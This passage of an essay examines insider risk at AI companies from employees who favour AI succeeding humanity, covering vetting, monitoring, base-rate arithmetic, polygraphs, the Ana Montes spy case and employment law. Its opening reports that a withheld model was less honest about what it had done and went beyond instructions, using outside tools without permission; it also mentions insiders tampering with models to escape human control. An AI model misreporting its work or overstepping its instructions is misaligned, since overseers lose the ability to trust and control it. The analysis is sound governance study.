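In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had already put a great deal of work into. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company had planned an October launch and that researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more prone to going beyond its instructions without asking permission, including by using outside tools when this might be unsafe. The model had improved in other ways and was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but Jain said developers had to balance this persistence against keeping it within its instructions.

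OpenAI announced its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference, when a new flagship model would have been especially useful. It still had a cheaper model to offer, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it lists as released on 29 September. The company kept to its decision and released a different version, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

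No public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted to launch GPT-6.1 Astra for successionist reasons, though the public account comes mostly from the company. If that account is accurate, the decision to hold back the release depended on testers reporting bad results and managers acting on them, and an insider in either job could have made a launch more likely. Holding back a release doesn't remove the risks of using the model inside the company. Mint notes that many of the known security incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that the company never intended to release.

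At a company where one executive has the final say, that person could overrule similar test results and launch the model without breaking any rule. Definitions that depend on unauthorised conduct miss this executive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, for example, treat the unauthorised transfer of an insight as a security breach even if the person had legitimate access to it. This covers an engineer who passes on a secret, but not an executive who can authorise the transfer. NPSA's former definition of an insider had a similar gap because it required an unauthorised purpose. Its current definition includes executives, but only because it includes everyone with access.

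The narrow definition of an insider, which requires betraying an organisation's trust, works slightly better. An executive who hid test results from the board in order to free a model from human control would betray the board's trust, even if the executive had the authority to approve the launch. An executive who openly explained the risks and then approved the launch would not be an insider, however much harm followed.

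If an executive lawfully decides to release a dangerous system, the board should be the one to intervene. Directors are supposed to supervise executives, while security staff usually work for them. If security staff could treat a lawful decision as a betrayal, they would have a power over the company that nobody had given them. But the board may not prevent the release. The directors may agree with the executive, or a founder may control enough votes to replace them. They also answer mainly to the company and its shareholders, while much of the harm would fall on other people. Some personnel security safeguards, such as a two-person rule, could therefore apply to executives as well as engineers, provided that executives could not waive them.

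Good governance at one company would not remove the unilateralist's curse among companies. Armstrong was particularly concerned about large technology firms, because they can give a new product to huge numbers of people before regulators react. Suppose five companies could each publish the weights of an equally dangerous model, and their executives made the same kind of errors as in the example with four people. There would be a 58 per cent chance that at least one company published. This calculation is for people who want only the common good. Companies also hope to profit from their releases, so the real problem may be worse. Bostrom and colleagues describe the same difficulty with national laws, because the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to allow it.

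### Ordinary reasons for open release

Many people want AI companies to publish their models for reasons that have nothing to do with AI succession. Guzman reports that some researchers hope outsiders will find flaws and biases that a developer and its partners missed, while critics worry about what malicious users could do with the same access. Open models also help competition, because universities and small companies can build on them without depending on a few large suppliers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights companies should share, and say it is highly contested whether spreading broad improvements in AI is good for society.

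An employee who argues for publishing model weights may want to keep any one company from having too much power. A successionist might oppose publication, because strangers could then retrain or mistreat a model that the successionist considered worthy of inheriting the future. Support for open release is therefore not a sign of successionism.

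## What vetting and monitoring can detect

A company trying to find a successionist among its staff would need to look for signs that honest employees rarely show. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary by Martin and Mercer for the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes "pre-trust" measures, such as screening applicants, from "in-trust" measures, such as monitoring people once they have access. Martin and Mercer say that security staff struggle to identify valid signs that someone is becoming a risk, and that many established personnel security practices rest on only limited evidence.

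### Pre-employment checks and security clearance

Before hiring, employers usually confirm an applicant's identity, qualifications and work history, ask for references, and may check for a criminal record. These checks can reveal lies about an applicant's past, but most successionists would have no need to lie about theirs. A successionist with a genuine doctorate and good references would pass.

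Governments investigate people more deeply before trusting them with secrets. In the United States, officials called adjudicators decide whether someone may see classified information or hold a sensitive post, and they follow the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). An AI company's employees would go through this process only if they needed such access for government work. The guidelines cover 13 subjects, which fall roughly into four groups:

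- loyalty: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference
- conduct: personal conduct, sexual behaviour and criminal conduct
- personal difficulties: money, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions
- work and security: handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology

Adjudicators consider a person's whole life, including the good parts, and must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security.

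Allegiance seems the most relevant subject in the guidelines, which state that "there is no positive test for allegiance". Adjudicators therefore look for signs of disloyalty, including supporting sabotage or terrorism against the United States, sympathising with people who use force or other illegal means to influence the government, and putting another country's interests above America's. A successionist may put a future AI's interests above those of every country, but the last sign covers only loyalty to another country, and hoping that an AI will inherit the world doesn't amount to supporting a crime.

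The guidelines on foreign ties fit even less well, because they cover only loyalties to a foreign person, group or government. A successionist might have no foreign friends and no second passport. The financial guideline covers debt, gambling and unexplained wealth. An engineer at a leading AI company may well be rich, but the company's pay would explain the wealth.

The personal conduct guideline comes closer to covering the succession view. It lets adjudicators count unfavourable information that falls under no other guideline, if it suggests that someone has poor judgement or can't be trusted. An adjudicator who found the view alarming might try to use this provision, but would have to explain why an opinion about the distant future makes someone unreliable now. Lying to an investigator about the opinion would count against an applicant much more clearly than holding it.

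The guideline on outside activities covers paid or voluntary work for any organisation that discusses or publishes material on protected technology. Someone who helped to run either a successionist society or a campaign against AI succession might have to report it.

The technology guideline covers unauthorised changes to a computer system or its data, which would include secretly altering a model. Adjudicators can apply it only after someone has discovered the change. They can excuse a minor misuse if the person's sole purpose was to make the organisation more efficient and effective. xAI gave a similar reason for the February 2025 change to Grok, saying that the employee thought it would help.

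### The critical path to an insider attack

Vetting can continue after someone is hired, and many security teams now organise it around a model of how employees become dangerous. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) draws on past cases to describe four steps that tend to come before a hostile act. The steps usually occur in roughly the same order, and the risk grows as they accumulate. Very few employees go through all four, and good management can still stop someone who has.

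The table lists the steps, with figures from studies that Shaw and Sellers cite. The last column is an inference about a successionist who enjoys the job and earns a high salary.

| Step | What it includes | Evidence from past cases | A contented successionist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predispositions | Psychiatric or alcohol problems, a difficult personality, earlier rule-breaking, risky contacts or travel | 20 of 24 convicted American spies had difficulties with alcohol | Might have none, unless friends who share the belief count as risky contacts |
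| Stressors | Bereavement, debt, bad reviews or conflict at work | 92 per cent of insiders in one study had a bad experience at work before giving secrets to a foreign government | Might have no unusual stress |
| Concerning behaviour | Absences, arguments or security violations | 80 per cent of offenders in one study had already come to their employer's attention | Might be an excellent colleague |
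| Poor organisational response | Managers ignore the problem, investigate it badly or make it worse | Dismissed employees carried out more than 80 per cent of incidents in a study of computer sabotage | Would give managers nothing to respond to |

Shaw and Sellers write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". This may be true of most insiders, but it is hard to reconcile with McCauley and Moskalenko's "caring-compelled" radicals, who seem normal and sociable. Even if nobody who deceives colleagues for years is really well adjusted, an employer can't use maladjustment to predict betrayal when the betrayal is the only evidence of it.

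Shaw's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* describes later additions to the model, one of which fits a successionist better. "Social identity stress" is the strain employees feel when their values conflict with their organisation's, as some employees' did over public health measures during the Covid pandemic. A successionist might be happy while a company raced ahead and unhappy when it cancelled a release. But an employee worried about safety would feel similar strain when the company sped up, so the strain doesn't distinguish one from the other.

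The critical path model has had limited testing. *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening to Prevent Insider Attacks* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, 2019) considers whether the US Department of Defense should screen every applicant for the predispositions in the model's first step. It draws on published research and interviews with nine experts. It finds solid evidence that predispositions are related to insider risk, but concludes that screening everyone would be premature. Few studies contain psychological data on insiders, and many of those rely on assessments that psychologists made after the attack. Its preface calls the critical path a descriptive framework, not a predictive one.

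Shaw and Sellers also give no comparable figures for loyal employees. Over several years, many people get a poor review or fall out with a colleague. If 92 per cent of loyal employees had also had a bad experience at work, an employer could learn nothing from the figure for insiders. If 46 per cent had, such an experience would roughly double the odds that an employee was an insider, but the odds would still be very low.

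Security teams can now use the model to produce a score. Shaw describes one application that takes about two hours to assess a new case and a shorter index that takes about 20 minutes. Different assessors using the application give similar scores to the same person, and scores from the index closely match those from the longer version. These results show that the tools are consistent, but assessors could agree on a score that predicts nothing. Shaw and Sellers say the science of determining security risks "remains in its infancy" and recommend their model mainly for deciding whom to look at first.

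Psychological tests would probably do little to find a successionist. The research that Baweja and colleagues reviewed links insider attacks to narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, traits that include selfishness, manipulation and a lack of empathy. A successionist who worried about the suffering of machines might score well on empathy. Applicants also have a reason to present themselves favourably, so Baweja and colleagues recommend tests with built-in measures of dishonest answering. They would concentrate screening on the jobs with the greatest risk, and test people again if colleagues or supervisors raise concerns, because a person's risk changes over time.

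### Computer and behavioural monitoring

Monitoring software records what employees do on a company's systems and compares it with the company's rules, their own usual activity or the activity of colleagues in similar jobs. It might alert security staff when someone copies an unusual amount of data or opens files unrelated to their work. An analyst then checks whether there is an innocent explanation.

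Monitoring works best when an insider has to move data. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up about two terabytes, and very few employees would have a reason to send that much data outside the company. Security staff can therefore investigate every such transfer, whatever the employee's motive.

A biased judgement involves no such event. Suppose two researchers see the same worrying test result, and one reports that it needs more work while the other says it doesn't matter. Both have opened the same file and written to the same manager. The software can record what each decided, but someone would have to know the right answer to say which decision was suspicious. METR and Anthropic have disagreed on questions like this, so a program that looks for unusual activity is unlikely to settle them.

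Tampering with a model is harder to detect than theft but easier to detect than biased judgement. A company can record changes to its models, but engineers make them routinely. Monitoring can help if the company also records which changes were approved, because security staff can then look for unapproved ones. It helps much less if someone approved a bad change.

Some programs also analyse what employees write. Shaw describes one that looks for disgruntlement, which it measures as much more anger, blame and victimisation than a person's peers express. He says this measure has separated merely unhappy employees from those who showed indicators of insider risk. Those indicators are only warning signs, so the result doesn't show that the program can predict an attack. The program might flag a successionist who sounded angry because they thought the company was mistreating its models, but it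 would not flag one who wrote cheerfully about future machine minds.

Colleagues can sometimes notice what software misses. In a study of attacks on the computer systems of financial firms, which Shaw and Sellers cite, the insider's planning was noticeable in 37 per cent of cases. This is a reason to make it easy for employees to report concerns, although in most cases the planning was not noticeable.

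### Ana Montes

Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), spied for Cuba for more than 16 years because she believed it was right. She served a foreign state and met its intelligence officers, so her case is only an analogy for a successionist. But the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) shows in detail how she passed a long series of checks.

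Montes joined the Department of Justice as a clerk typist in 1979. The FBI completed her background investigation the next year, before she became a spy, and the people it interviewed described her as loyal and very moral. While working at the department, she took a graduate course at Johns Hopkins University, where she became outraged by American support for the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Most of the students and professors around her shared her opinion.

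In 1984 a fellow student who was secretly working for Cuba asked Montes if she would help some friends translate news articles about Nicaragua. At dinner in New York that December, Montes met a Cuban intelligence officer and agreed without hesitation to help. She later said she would have refused any payment. The Inspector General's office found no credible evidence that she had received anything like the sums Russia paid Aldrich Ames and the FBI agent Robert Hanssen.

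She started work at the DIA in September 1985. The agency did not then routinely give applicants polygraph or psychological tests. Before she left the Department of Justice, an official there had suggested that she was disloyal because she opposed American policy on Nicaragua. In February 1986 the DIA granted her a waiver to see especially sensitive intelligence before the investigation of her was complete, which was a fairly common practice for new staff. When an investigator raised the question of her loyalty in June, she replied that citizens had a right to disagree with their government, and the agency let her keep her access.

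When investigators reviewed Montes again in 1991, five colleagues and supervisors spoke well of her. She admitted giving false information about her past on her job application. A reviewer wrote that she seemed to have a tendency to "twist the truth" and that her honesty was still of some concern. But the lie was six years old, and the agency renewed her access. By the end of 1994 she had also passed a polygraph.

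Meanwhile, she did very well at work. Managers gave her their hardest problems, and she won one of the highest awards for American intelligence staff. Many colleagues knew her views on Nicaragua and Cuba, but apparently none thought them extreme enough to worry about. One supervisor knew that her politics leaned to the left but never questioned her loyalty.

In February 1996 Cuba shot down aircraft belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group. The day before, Montes had arranged for American officials to meet representatives of a Washington think tank. The day after, one of those representatives told the press that the United States shared the blame. A DIA colleague suspected that Cuba had planned all this to influence public opinion, and that Montes was involved. He had also heard that she left an emergency task force at the Pentagon early after a telephone call upset her. Montes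 said she had left because she was exhausted.

The colleague reported his suspicions in April, and a DIA agent interviewed Montes in November. She relaxed when she realised the questions were about the aircraft, and she answered them satisfactorily. Other officials confirmed her account of the meeting, so the agent could not substantiate the allegation. A routine reinvestigation that ended in March 1997 found nothing of concern.

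By 1998 the American authorities were searching for an unidentified Cuban agent. Investigators first thought the agent probably worked for the CIA. One important clue was that the agent had travelled to the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, but the military routinely destroyed some of the relevant flight records after six months. According to the Inspector General's office, rivalry and personal rancour between agencies persisted through much of the case. Once investigators identified Montes as a suspect, they worked quickly and well. FBI agents arrested her at her office on 21 September 2001. She pleaded guilty the following year and received a 25-year sentence.

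The official who questioned Montes's loyalty in the 1980s had no evidence beyond her opinions, and her answer about a citizen's rights was correct. An agency that rejected everyone who gave that answer would have lost many loyal analysts. The colleague who reported her in 1996 had more grounds for suspicion, but his report concerned one event. The agent could not confirm that Montes had helped Cuba exploit the shootdown, but that did not settle whether she was a spy. Her 1991 admission that she had lied on an application form was probably the best opportunity to detect her, because it was evidence of dishonesty. But an old lie would not have shown that she worked for Cuba.

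In the Montes case, investigators finally had a reason to look for a spy because they knew that Cuba had one. A company with a lone successionist would have no such lead. Its investigators might instead start with a tampered model and trace the changes to the people who made them, if the records still existed. The Montes investigators had better clues than that, but one counter-intelligence official still said that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky".

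Shaw and Sellers use Montes as an example of the critical path model. They point to her foreign travel, her early departure from the Pentagon and the way she alienated other specialists. These signs are easier to interpret in hindsight. The model's second step fits her less well, because she called her working conditions at the DIA superb. She was also spying before the agency hired her, so nothing there could have led her to start.

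Montes was an imperfect example of a well-adjusted believer. Analysts who assessed the damage she caused thought she acted partly because she had an immature personality and wanted to retaliate against authority. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General also noted that she, like Ames and Hanssen, had poor social skills and a sense of intellectual superiority. Many harmless people have both traits, and her supervisors trusted her despite them.

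### When people state their beliefs openly

Many successionists, including Faggella and Druggan, state their views in public, whereas spies seldom do once they have started spying. An investigator may therefore be able to learn what someone thinks from their posts. One American directive in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent* collection covers the use of public social media information in vetting. An adjudicator who found a successionist post would still have to decide which of the 13 subjects it fell under.

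An open statement is good evidence that someone holds a belief but poor evidence that they will act on it secretly. People who have decided to deceive an employer have a reason to say less, though they may have spoken freely for years beforehand, as Montes did at university. Their old posts could then help investigators who already had other grounds for suspicion, such as an unexplained change to a model.

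The details of what a person says also matter, because general attitudes are a poor guide to specific behaviour. A company has reason to question an engineer who says it would be right to falsify a safety test to help an AI successor, and equal reason to question one who says it would be right to sabotage AI to save humanity.

Dismissing someone for a statement, as xAI did with Druggan, removes their access, which is a benefit if they were dangerous. But it may also teach colleagues who share the view to keep quiet. Montes said after her arrest that the 1986 interview had taught her to be much more careful about expressing her opinions, although the agency had not punished her. She already had a secret to protect, so her reaction is only weak evidence of how honest employees would behave, though they might stay quiet to keep their jobs.

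If employees did stop talking, the company would find it harder to notice when someone's views became more extreme, and colleagues would have fewer chances to object. A successionist who discusses a drastic idea at lunch may hear that a rushed successor could be worthless, or learn that nobody else thinks the idea is wise. One who can't mention it at work may discuss it only with people who already agree.

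Dismissal can also create a grievance. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' communications and attacked the company's computers several years later. He said his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him. Shaw also warns that managers can increase the risk by overreacting to an employee's harmless contacts. A successionist who had only a belief before being dismissed might then also want revenge, and would still know a great deal about how the company builds its models.

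Companies can do more than either ignore a statement or dismiss the person who made it. American adjudicators, for example, can grant access on conditions such as extra monitoring or limits on what someone may see. A company that imposed such conditions because of an opinion alone might still teach others to stay silent. Applying them to everyone in an especially sensitive job would be easier to justify.

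A manager could also ask an openly successionist employee whether they would carry out a decision to restrict a model or shut it down. Someone who honestly said no could move to work that didn't involve such decisions. Someone who planned to betray the company would presumably say yes, so the answer would reveal little about the employees the company most needs to worry about. But the company would learn which instructions its honest employees were unwilling to follow before it needed those instructions carried out.

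## False alarms and their cost to staff and dissenters

Even a fairly accurate test for successionist insiders would mostly flag harmless employees, because the base rate, the share of staff who would betray their employer, is so low. A test that wrongly flags only a few in every hundred harmless employees would still produce more false positives than correct flags.

### Base rates and Bayes' rule

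Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, five of whom would act covertly to help an AI successor. A test that catches 80 per cent of such people and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else would flag four of the five, along with about 250 of the 4,995 harmless employees.

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, gives the chance that a flagged employee would act. The vertical bar means "given that":

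P(would act | flagged) = P(flagged | would act) × P(would act) ÷ P(flagged)

The chance that a randomly chosen employee would act is 5 in 5,000, or 0.001. The test flags 80 per cent of such employees, so the chance that a randomly chosen employee would act and be flagged is 0.0008. Adding the false positives, 0.05 × 0.999, brings the overall chance of a flag to about 0.0508. The chance that a flagged employee would act is therefore 0.0008 / 0.0508, or about 1.6 per cent. This is nearly 16 times the chance for a randomly chosen employee, but a flagged employee is still almost certainly harmless.

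For half the flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 1,250. If the company ran the test every year and the errors fell on different people at random, it would wrongly flag 23 per cent of harmless staff at least once in five years.

Even a perfect test of belief would hardly help. Suppose that 250 of the 5,000 staff hold the succession view, including all five who would act on it. The test would flag all 250, including 245 who would not act on it. Because so few people act on a radical opinion, only 2 per cent of those flagged would be threats, compared with 1.6 per cent for the flawed test. The perfect test would also miss anyone who planned to betray the company for money or revenge.

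Both calculations assume the company has five insiders. Nobody has documented a successionist insider anywhere, so a real company may have none, and every flag would then be a false alarm.

### The polygraph calculation

American government scientists have faced this problem with the polygraph, or lie detector, which records bodily responses such as heart rate while a person answers questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the evidence for using polygraphs in security screening, gives the example of 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. The example assumes a more accurate test than the research supports. At a sensitive setting, the test catches eight of the ten spies but wrongly flags 1,598 loyal employees. At a less sensitive setting, it wrongly flags only 39 loyal employees but misses eight of the spies.

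| Test | Insiders caught | Insiders missed | Harmless people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed test, 5,000 staff | 4 | 1 | about 250 | 1.6% |
| Perfect test of belief, 5,000 staff | 5 | 0 | 245 | 2% |
| Polygraph, sensitive setting, 10,000 staff | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph, strict setting, 10,000 staff | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

The strict setting classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure, but a test that simply cleared everyone would be correct for 99.9 per cent.

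Screening employees with a polygraph is also harder than using one in a criminal investigation. An investigator can ask whether someone took a particular file home yesterday, but a screener has to ask general questions, which honest people may not be sure how to answer truthfully. A question about what an employee might do for an AI would be even vaguer. All 57 studies that the National Research Council used to estimate polygraph accuracy involved specific incidents, mostly mock crimes.

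There is some evidence that truthful people show the same bodily responses as liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or know that others think they are guilty. If a company had told its staff that it considered successionists dangerous, it might therefore get more false positives from harmless successionists.

The National Research Council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. It accepted that they might still deter some wrongdoing and prompt some confessions, because people believe they work. The US Department of Energy, whose screening program had prompted the review, later narrowed the program from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

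Private employers in the United States mostly can't use the polygraph. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) cites Senate testimony that wrong results harmed an estimated 400,000 workers a year before Congress banned such tests. Congress exempted government agencies from the ban.

### When a weak test is worth using

A company could reply that it could review flagged employees' work more closely for a while instead of dismissing them, and that most of them would lose very little. Doctors do something similar when they follow a cheap screening test with a more accurate one.

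A good second test can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of real insiders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless people. Of the 254 employees whom the first test flagged, it would flag about six, and three or four of those would be real insiders. But this works only if the two tests make different mistakes. An interviewer who knows that someone failed the first test, or who finds the same opinions alarming, may repeat its errors. The National Research Council found no accurate follow-up test for the polygraph, and no serious research on combining it with other kinds of screening. It advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate further.

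Whether a follow-up is worthwhile depends on its cost and on how much harm it could prevent. Let *p* be the chance that the person under review would act, *d* the chance that the review would stop them, *L* the harm they would otherwise do, and *c* the cost of the review. The review is worth doing when:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a review costs $20,000 and has an even chance of stopping an insider. For an employee whom the flawed test flagged, *p* is 1.6 per cent, so the review is worthwhile if the harm would exceed about $2.5 million. For an employee whom the test cleared, *p* is about one in 4,700, so the harm would have to exceed about $190 million.

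The test therefore helps only when the possible harm falls between those two figures. Below that range the company shouldn't review anyone, and above it the company should review everyone, including the people the test cleared. The harm from someone publishing the weights of a dangerous model could well exceed $190 million, so the reply is weakest for the acts a company most wants to prevent. A company with too few reviewers could still use the flags to decide whose work to check first.

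The cost of a review also includes its effect on the employee. If one in ten flagged employees resigned in anger and each cost $500,000 to replace, the average cost of a review would rise from $20,000 to $70,000, and the harm would have to exceed about $9 million to justify a review. The National Research Council warned that screening can drive away skilled people who receive a false positive and others who fear one.

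### Dissent that looks like disloyalty

A company that monitored its staff for dangerous beliefs about AI would also flag many who think AI development is too dangerous. Employees who want AI to replace humanity and employees who are terrified that it will may read the same essays, use the same words, and think the company's leaders are making a historic mistake.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He urged other researchers to consider whether to put their heads down or "call for different conditions". Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which draws on the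 Wall Street Journal, adds that he had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and thought its efforts were sincere. He had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that surpassed people unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

A security team could have seen several of the usual warning signs in what Coxon did. He objected to his employer's strategy on moral grounds, was about to leave, and appealed to other researchers to act. But neither report says that he misused his access. His conduct was close to the opposite of covert betrayal, because he stated his objection under his own name and gave up his job.

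His fears were also common at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance of this within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that concern was greater among more senior employees. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for ways to slow automated AI development. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, the signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

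A program that flagged talk of human extinction would flag Hubinger, and one that flagged support for slowing the industry down would flag his chief executive. Someone would have to read each message in context to find out whether its author welcomed extinction or wanted to prevent it. At a company where thousands of people discuss the subject every week, that would be a lot of messages, and employees would know that someone was reading them.

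Some worried employees might also betray the company, for example by sabotaging a model they expected to kill everyone. But presumably very few would, so a test for this belief, too, would mostly flag people who would not.

A manager may also sincerely see a safety complaint as obstruction. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who now heads the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, in June 2026. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his allegation that xAI dismissed him in September 2025 for raising concerns about its chatbot, Grok, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. Neither company had commented when Claims Journal published the article.

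Kim alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Kim's supervisor, one of xAI's founders, ignored those instructions. If this is true, Kim was doing what the head of the company wanted by continuing to object. A security team that asked only the supervisor could have concluded that Kim was disloyal.

Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports a further allegation that the supervisor told Kim "AI will kill us all anyway". Even if the supervisor said this, it could have been despair, impatience or a bleak joke, and it would not show that the supervisor wanted it to happen.

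xAI also dismissed Druggan in 2025, and he attributed this to his posts about AI philosophy. If both men are right about why they lost their jobs, employees could have lost their jobs at the same company for caring too little about human survival or too much about safety. A cautious colleague might decide to say nothing about either.

That silence would make real insiders harder to catch, because a company depends on colleagues to question a researcher who dismisses a worrying test result. An employee who does so may have a lot to lose. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a law firm's account of the case, says Kim alleges that he forfeited shares when he lost his job.

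An employee who lies about a test result or bypasses a required approval has betrayed the company, whatever their opinions. Sharing confidential information is harder to judge, because the law sometimes protects employees who disclose a company's secrets to the government.

### Politics and the law in California

No law discussed here mentions the succession view, and no court seems to have applied one to it in a reported case. California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, has protected employees' political activity since 1915. Its Labor Code forbids private employers from adopting policies that control their employees' political activities or affiliations, or from threatening dismissal to change them.

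*Let's talk politics* (Abraham and Jhaveri-Weeks, 2024) explains that California courts interpret political activity broadly. The term covers supporting a cause and trying to persuade others to accept it, even if no party or election is involved. In a 2023 case, a talk show host lost his job after tweeting "ALL LIVES MATTER" during protests over the police killing of George Floyd. The court allowed his claim to proceed because he alleged that his employer had dismissed him over a political disagreement.

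An employer is liable only if its motive was political. In *Politics in a California Workplace*, Kelley and Torres describe a financial adviser who won a seat on a county board. His company told him to choose between the two jobs and dismissed him when he refused. A federal appeals court sided with the company because he couldn't do both jobs at once. Employers can also discipline staff whose political activity seriously disrupts the business or their own work, according to Legal Aid at Work's *Your Workplace Rights as a Political Protester*.

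An employee who campaigned for AI systems to have legal rights would probably be engaging in political activity. It is much less clear that the law would cover someone who thought human extinction would be acceptable on a cosmic scale but did not plan to campaign. A company might also argue that it had dismissed a successionist to protect its models rather than because of the employee's politics. No court seems to have decided whether such a dismissal would be politically motivated.

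Secretly held beliefs may have some protection too. Van de Kamp and Kempsky (1986), in the California attorney general's *Opinion No. 85-404*, concluded that the same provisions protected employees whom an employer merely suspected of being gay. They could not imagine that legislators had meant to protect open Democrats while letting companies dismiss those they suspected of being Democrats in secret. Attorney general opinions don't bind courts, but this one suggests that a company would gain no legal advantage by inferring employees' politics from their messages.

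The law may also limit milder responses. Van de Kamp and Kempsky say that any reduction in an employee's status or benefits counts as a loss of employment under these provisions. Moving a successionist to less sensitive work might therefore count, though a brief extra check of their code might not. The provisions may also cover job applicants, so an interviewer who asked about AI succession and rejected everyone who favoured it would be taking a legal risk. Asking whether an applicant would follow an instruction to shut down a model seems safer, because it concerns the job.

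### Whistleblowers under SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees who report dangers at companies that develop the most powerful AI models. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with authority over the matter. The section that FindLaw reproduces covers reports that the developer has broken the law's safety rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

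SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with certain weapons, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. An employee who found that a model was escaping human control could therefore be protected for reporting it, if the possible harm was large enough.

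Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and must update them on the investigation every month and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several gaps in the law. Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, and it isn't clear who that includes. Contractors have no protection, although companies often hire them to test models. The law doesn't explicitly protect public warnings or forbid companies from trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The state's penalty for retaliation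 is at most $10,000.

Kim probably can't use SB 53, because xAI dismissed him before the law took effect. California's older whistleblower law protects reports of suspected lawbreaking but not reports of danger alone. This may be why Kim alleges in his complaint that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would commit unlawful acts.

It is also unclear whether SB 53 would protect an employee who reported a suspicion that a colleague was secretly tampering with a model. The law covers dangers from "the frontier developer's activities", and a company could argue that an insider's secret act was not its own activity. The whistleblower could reply that the company was still developing and selling the altered model. A successionist who reported a genuine danger would have the same protection as anyone else, since that protection doesn't depend on the whistleblower's beliefs.

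### Philosophical belief in Britain

British law protects some philosophical beliefs directly, which matters to companies such as Google DeepMind, whose headquarters are in London. The main test comes from the 2009 case *Grainger Plc and Others v Nicholson*. Tim Nicholson said that his employer had dismissed him for his belief in man-made climate change, which affected how he travelled, what he ate and how he disposed of his rubbish. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the law could protect such a belief if it met five conditions:

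- The person genuinely holds it.
- It is a belief, and not an opinion based on the information currently available.
- It concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
- It is sufficiently cogent, serious, cohesive and important.
- It is worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity and not in conflict with other people's fundamental rights.

UK Human Rights Blog's *The Grainger case* (2010) explains that, after winning this argument, Nicholson still had to answer questions about whether his belief was genuine and show that it was the reason for his dismissal. Ecolex, a database of environmental law, notes that the tribunal did not exclude beliefs for being political or based on science.

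Some versions of the succession view might pass. A forecast that AI will surpass people within ten years looks like an opinion based on current information, but a settled conviction that machine minds could matter as much as human ones looks more like a belief. That conviction also concerns a weighty subject, and some people who hold it have thought about it carefully for years.

The condition about dignity and other people's rights would probably cause the most argument, because a tribunal might be reluctant to protect the belief that humanity's disappearance would be acceptable. The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Forstater v CGD Europe and others judgment*, from a later case about gender-critical beliefs, held that this condition excludes only beliefs akin to Nazism or totalitarianism, so a belief can offend people and still qualify. On that reading, someone who could accept a peaceful handover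 to AI has a reasonable claim to protection, while someone who thinks machines should rule whether or not people consent has a much weaker one.

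## Safeguards that work whatever the motive

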